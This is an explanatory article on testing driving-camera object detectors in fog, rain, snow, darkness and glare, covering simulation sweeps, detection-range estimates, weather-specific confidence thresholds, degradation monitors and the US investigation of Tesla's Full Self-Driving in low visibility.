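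Distance probably explains part of this spread. Under the earlier formula for detection range, fog must be twice as dense to hide a car at 50 m as to hide the same car at 100 m. A detector would therefore seem more robust when tested on photographs with nearer cars. Reporting the first failure separately for each distance, with fog density given as β, would remove this problem.

A detector may also recover after its first failure. With snow, the average confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% and then rose again. With rain, it fell suddenly at about 40% and 60%. Pettersen and Zhu blame the image filters because the changes affected every detector at once. The low scores for snow may therefore reflect a sudden change in the filter more than a weakness in the detectors.

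The results for darkness are probably too optimistic, because darkening a finished daytime photograph doesn't add the shot noise, glare or lit lamps of a real night. Confidence barely changed until the images were 90 to 95% darker, and the paper concludes that the detectors can work well at night. But on real night images, the five detectors in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* lost at least half their mAP.

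A second experiment used the method to test whether further training helps. A university racing team had trained a YOLOv5s model to find traffic cones, then trained it further on images with the seven effects. The average first failure rose from 65% to 92.5% for sun flare and from 83.9% to 89.6% overall. The overall average does not show that, with snow, even the best of the retrained versions failed earlier than the original, at 69.7% instead of 72.4%.

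### A sweep through CARLA's weather

Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, tested combinations of effects in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. A simulated car drove towards a stop sign at 48 km/h while five detectors processed the camera images. The team set cloudiness, precipitation, fog density, sun direction and sun height to three values each, and hid the sign to four degrees. Testing every combination took 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs. A further 1,056 runs used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction, including graffiti on the sign.

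To pass, the five detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, which is the car's stopping distance on a dry road. This criterion is more useful than recall alone because a detection at 12 m comes too late for the car to stop at the sign.

To look for interactions, the team drew ten charts for each detector, one for every pair of weather settings. Fog density and sun height had the greatest effect, and the chart for that pair shows that YOLOv8 performed worst in dense fog with the sun below the horizon.

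However, the charts plot the spread of the confidence scores, which is a poor measure of failure. The spread is large when a detector finds the sign only some of the time, but it falls to zero when the detector misses the sign every time. The paper warns that a small spread with low confidence means all the detectors have failed. Average confidence or recall would have measured the interaction more directly.

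Four of the published runs have the same ambulance partly blocking the sign, so they allow a rough comparison.

| Weather | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day | about 13.5 m |
| Rain at night | about 12.5 m |
| Rain and some cloud by day | 11 to 12 m |
| Rain, fog and heavy cloud at night | 11 to 12 m |

Adding the weather delayed detection by only one to three metres. In clear weather without an ambulance, the detectors passed the mark well before 25.55 m. So the ambulance caused most of the delay in all four runs, probably because it blocked the sign until the car was close. An engineer who saw only the last run could easily have blamed the fog. The team chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't measure the average effect of the weather.

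The rainy night run also shows why a test should follow an object over time. Average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. A planner that had begun to brake might have stopped braking during the drop.

The sweep can't separate the effects of rain because it used CARLA's combined precipitation setting. The test was too lenient in rain because the pass mark stayed at 25.55 m, although by the paper's formula the car needs about 51 m to stop on a wet road, twice the dry distance. The team reports that testing every combination left no time for finer steps or more factors. With five settings at three values each, testing only single changes and pairs takes 51 versions, compared with 243 for all combinations.

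### Detection range in real rain

To calculate the Perception Characteristics Distance introduced earlier, Jiang and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the detector's score (IoU multiplied by confidence) as a function of distance. They find the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes and estimate the scatter separately for each range between them. They use the curve and the scatter to calculate the probability that the score exceeds a threshold at each distance.

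This takes flicker into account. Suppose two detectors both have an average score of 0.6 at 60 m, and the threshold is 0.5. The steady detector, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, exceeds the threshold 84% of the time. The flickering detector, with a standard deviation of 0.2, exceeds it only 69% of the time. If the tester requires 80%, only the steady detector counts as reliable at 60 m.

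The calculation can also give a flickering detector a longer range than a steady one. If the average score is 0.4, the steady detector exceeds the threshold 16% of the time and the flickering one 31%, so only the flickering one would meet a requirement as low as 20%. The reported range is also the greatest distance that meets the requirement, even if the detector fails at some shorter distance. A plot of the probability at every distance would show those failures.

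The ranges for the red sedan, averaged over many thresholds, were as follows.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night with streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 m | 57 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| Grounding DINO | 93 m | 87 m | 30 m | 34 m |
| DyHead | 71 m | 66 m | 22 m | 37 m |
| YOLOX | 73 m | 52 m | 24 m | 32 m |
| GLIP | 60 m | 43 m | 37 m | 34 m |

Deformable DETR had the longest range in clear daylight and GLIP had the shortest. On a rainy night GLIP had the longest and Deformable DETR the shortest, so the results in good weather were not a reliable basis for choosing a detector for a rainy night.

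Comparing the first two columns isolates the combined effect of rain by day, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of streetlights in rain. The experiment has no clear-night condition, so it can't show how much of the large loss on a rainy night came from darkness alone or whether rain does more harm in the dark.

Streetlights lengthened the detection range for the sedan with four of the five detectors, but shortened it for the pedestrian dummy with all five. DyHead's range for the dummy fell from 10 m to 6 m. The effect of streetlights can therefore depend on the object, and averaging the "night with streetlights" results over classes would hide this.

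The dummy wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry. Jiang and colleagues noticed in early trials that the poncho made the dummy easier to see, so they used it in dry weather too. This keeps the comparison fair, but the measured ranges may be too long for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. Half of the dry images of the dummy were taken within 106 m, while half of the daytime rain images were taken within 156 m, so the rain result is based on fewer close images. GLIP's range for the dummy even rose from 27 m in dry weather to 35 m in daytime rain.

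The rain rate is uncertain too. The main paper gives 64 mm/h for all the rainy recordings, while its supplement describes two nominal rates, 20 and 40 mm/h, and doesn't separate the results by rate. A car 100 m away would keep 79% of its contrast through the rain veil at 20 mm/h and 60% at 64 mm/h, according to the extinction formula from Halder and colleagues. Researchers at another test track couldn't repeat the experiment without knowing which rate applies.

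### A confidence threshold for each kind of weather

Once a test has shown how many objects a detector misses in each condition, an engineer can lower the confidence threshold to recover some of them. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) left the YOLOv8x detector unchanged and set a separate threshold for each kind of weather, with a mathematical bound on the share of objects missed.

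The method, called conformal risk control, needs n labelled images from one kind of weather. For each possible threshold, the program calculates the share of objects missed in every image and takes the average, R. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable average, here 20%. The formula acts as if there were one extra image in which the detector missed everything. With 128 images, R has to be at most 19.4%, and with 20 images at most 16%. A smaller sample therefore forces the engineer to choose a more cautious threshold.

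Taylor and colleagues tested this on DAWN's photographs of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, above the 20% limit. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

Adjusting the threshold caused many more false alarms at night. On BDD100K's photographs, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds set for night images brought the miss rate back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car couldn't brake for all of them, so other software would have to discard most of them and might discard real objects too.

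The bound holds only if the new images are like random draws from the same collection as the n labelled ones. Real weather easily breaks this assumption. If the labelled images show fog with a visual range of 150 m and the car meets fog with a visual range of 50 m, the label "fog" is still correct but the bound no longer applies. Thousands of frames from one foggy morning don't represent fog in general either.

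Even when the assumption holds, the bound applies only to the average miss rate. A detector that misses nothing in four images and every object in a fifth still meets a 20% limit. A distant parked car also counts as much as a pedestrian 15 m ahead. Separate limits by distance and class would be more useful for braking, but each would need its own labelled images.

The car also has to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to do this from the camera image, but their programs couldn't reliably recognize fog.

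No score threshold can recover an object if the detector produces no box for it. Even with every box scoring at least 0.001 accepted, between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box, so this detector could not meet a 10% limit on missed objects. Better training might make some of these objects detectable. But if fog has reduced a car's contrast below the noise, the detector has nothing to score, and any box covering the car would be there by chance.

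The paper's main proposal lets the engineer choose the price instead. The engineer sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and a second model estimates the probability p that each box contains a real object. Keeping a box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ × p, so the program keeps the box if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the program keeps every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. This rule doesn't require a weather label, but it relies on accurate probabilities. In DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% limit were real, so the model underestimated their probabilities and the program would drop boxes it should have kept. Taylor and colleagues plan to combine this rule with a bound on misses but haven't done so yet.

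### Does the system notice that its camera is degraded?

A car could slow down or alert the driver if it could detect that its camera was no longer reliable. The detector's own output is a weak guide to this. Adding up 1 − p over the boxes it keeps, where p is its confidence in each box, gives an estimate of its false alarms, but a missed object has no box and adds nothing to the sum.

Checking whether several detectors agree sometimes helps. The NIST team drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it. At 16 km/h, the five detectors were confident from about 28 m. Their average confidence then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, and they disagreed strongly, so a monitor could have raised an alarm.

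At 40 km/h, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 m. They agreed almost perfectly because each gave the sign a confidence near zero, so a monitor that measured disagreement would have raised no alarm in the more dangerous case. All five were trained on the same COCO photographs, which may have given them similar weaknesses.

Measuring the image itself avoids this problem, but each cause needs a different measurement. A program could estimate fog from the contrast of lane markings at known distances. It could find a drop on the lens by looking for a patch that stays blurred while the scene moves behind it. It could measure glare by counting the pixels at their maximum value, and estimate noise from the camera's gain and exposure.

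Paired scenes can test such a monitor as well as the detector. The tester raises the fog in small steps and records the density at which recall for pedestrians at the stopping distance falls below an acceptable level, and the density at which the monitor gives its warning. The warning has to come first, and false warnings in clear scenes have to be rare enough that drivers don't ignore them. At 100 km/h, a car travels 111 m in the four seconds a driver might need to take over, so a warning that comes only after the car has entered dense fog may be too late.

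### The US investigation

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving centres on late warnings. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), Tesla introduced a system to detect degraded cameras when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. NHTSA is concerned that this system fails to recognise poor visibility or warn the driver properly. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, any alert came only immediately before impact.

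NHTSA's list of nine crashes may be incomplete. The agency was looking at six more in March 2026, and it believes gaps in Tesla's data and labels could have led to under-reporting.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis, which NHTSA must complete before it can seek a recall. The agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技 that cites the news site Electrek. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". Another concerns the degraded-camera alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow and silenced in 2024.

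NHTSA groups sun glare, fog and airborne dust together as reduced visibility, as CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* describes. This grouping makes sense for a regulator asking whether the car warned its driver in time, since the driver needs a warning in all three conditions. Radar could also help in all three.

The grouping is less useful for judging a change to the camera software, because glare degrades the image differently from fog and airborne dust, and dust can also settle on the glass. Tesla has since updated its system for detecting a degraded camera, and concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Neither Malay Mail nor Jalopnik gives the conditions in those three. If they all happened in sun glare, the update may not help drivers in fog.
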